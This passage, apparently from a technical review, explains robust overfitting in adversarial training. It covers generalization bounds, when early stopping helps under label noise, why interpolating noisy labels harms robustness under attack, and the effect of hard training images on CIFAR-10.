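With L = D = 1 and n = 50,000, t* is about 158 without an attack and about 10 when J = 0.01. When J = 0.04, a budget four times as large, t* is about 5. Larger budgets therefore require earlier stopping. Weight averaging halves the first two terms, so in this theory it reduces overfitting but does not eliminate it.

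Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at a fixed learning rate of 0.01, with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Late in training, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets, consistent with the bound. Robust overfitting therefore does not require a learning-rate drop.

The bound is a poor guide to the effect of data. Once J dominates, doubling n to 100,000 changes t* by about 0.1%, but in Wang, Pang and colleagues' experiments the gain from early stopping disappeared with 500,000 generated images. The bound is also only an upper limit and assumes a convex loss. Xiao and colleagues give a similar bound for non-convex losses, but it requires a learning rate that shrinks at every step.

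A newer analysis, *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, avoids the usual assumptions about the adversarial loss and attributes robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD, which can turn a tiny difference between two gradients into a large difference between the resulting attacks. The sign function cannot be the whole cause, because PGD with an ℓ2 budget normally rescales the gradient instead of taking its sign, and Rice and colleagues' ℓ2 runs also overfitted, though usually less.

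### Label noise in ordinary training

Early stopping is also a standard remedy for wrong labels in ordinary training, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) reported in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* that large networks often gain nothing from stopping early.

In one experiment, networks were trained to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, plus 1,400 pictures of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. A network can fit the random labels only by memorising them, so its error on the cars shows when it has done so. Small or shallow networks, and models with fixed features, became worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. But larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label,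 and early stopping gave them no visible benefit.

The main runs used squared loss without augmentation or weight decay. The pattern also held with cross-entropy, augmentation and a falling learning rate, and when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová present the pattern as an empirical hypothesis about image classification, since they cannot yet explain how deep networks achieve it.

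They could prove when it happens in a simpler model, a kernel method trained with squared loss on very high-dimensional data. A share ρ of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The kernel has a linear part of strength μ₁, which learns the rule, and a remaining part of strength μ⋆, which can fit individual labels. Early stopping helps only if

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star}>\left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\rho)^2}-1\right]^{-1/2}$$

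The threshold is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.83 when 20% are. A kernel with equal strengths should therefore train to the end in the first case and stop early in the second. The amount of data does not affect the threshold. The benefit of stopping early is small, a few tenths of a percentage point for one kernel mapped in detail.

A kernel exactly at the threshold, trained to the end, has a lower test error than any other kernel at any stopping time. Above the threshold, a well-chosen ridge penalty reaches the same error, but early stopping does not. The penalty has the same effect as strengthening the part of the kernel that fits individual labels, so it can correct the balance between the kernel's two parts exactly. Early stopping weights the directions differently and only approximates this correction. The explicit penalty also does better than early stopping in optimally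 tuned least squares, but not in adversarial training.

### Why adversarial training differs

Part of the difference comes from what the test measures. A network can memorise a wrong label by changing its output only in a small region around one image. Ordinary test images seldom fall into such a region, but an attacker can search for one near a test image. The behaviour of Rice and colleagues' Wide ResNet is consistent with this. Its clean error fell slightly in late training, much like that of the large networks in the label-noise experiment, while its robust error rose by 8.2 points.

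Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, make this precise. In ordinary regression, some methods that fit every noisy training label exactly still learn at the best possible rate. Under attack, every method that fits the labels to within δ has an additional error of at least the order of

$$\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\ \|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

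where r is the attack radius and ξ_i is the noise in the label of training input X_i. The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The attacker can move a test input x onto whichever training point within reach has the worst noise.

If the noise has variance 1 and the fit is exact, one training point within the adversary's reach adds about 1 to the squared error. With 100 points within reach, the largest squared noise value averages more than 7. More data can therefore make an interpolating model less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. A looser fit, with a large enough δ, avoids this loss of robustness.

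Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, obtained a matching result for training time. Very wide networks in the kernel regime, trained without attacks and stopped at the right time, learn smooth functions at the best possible rate even when an attacker perturbs the test inputs. If training continues until the networks fit the training data exactly, their error under attack grows without limit. Hou and colleagues also proved that a "spiky" kernel method, which fits the training data exactly and still predicts well on clean inputs, has infinite error under attack after a finite training time.

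Both papers on regression assume noisy labels, but few CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. Dong and colleagues argue, however, that the correct labels of ambiguous images can act like wrong ones in adversarial training. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average loss during training and trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of 10,000.

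PGD training at 8/255 caused robust overfitting on a random 10,000 images but not on the easiest 10,000. On the hardest 10,000, test error stayed close to chance even with longer training and other optimisers, although ordinary training on the same images gave a useful classifier. Hard images did more harm as the perturbation budget grew, and Liu and colleagues proved the same for a simple linear classifier. Removing the hard images was not the best remedy.

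Robust overfitting is not inevitable in theory. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) shows that a two-layer transformer can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still have a small robust test error, provided the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbations are small enough. With larger perturbations the guarantee no longer holds, which is consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 networks do not overfit at small perturbation budgets.
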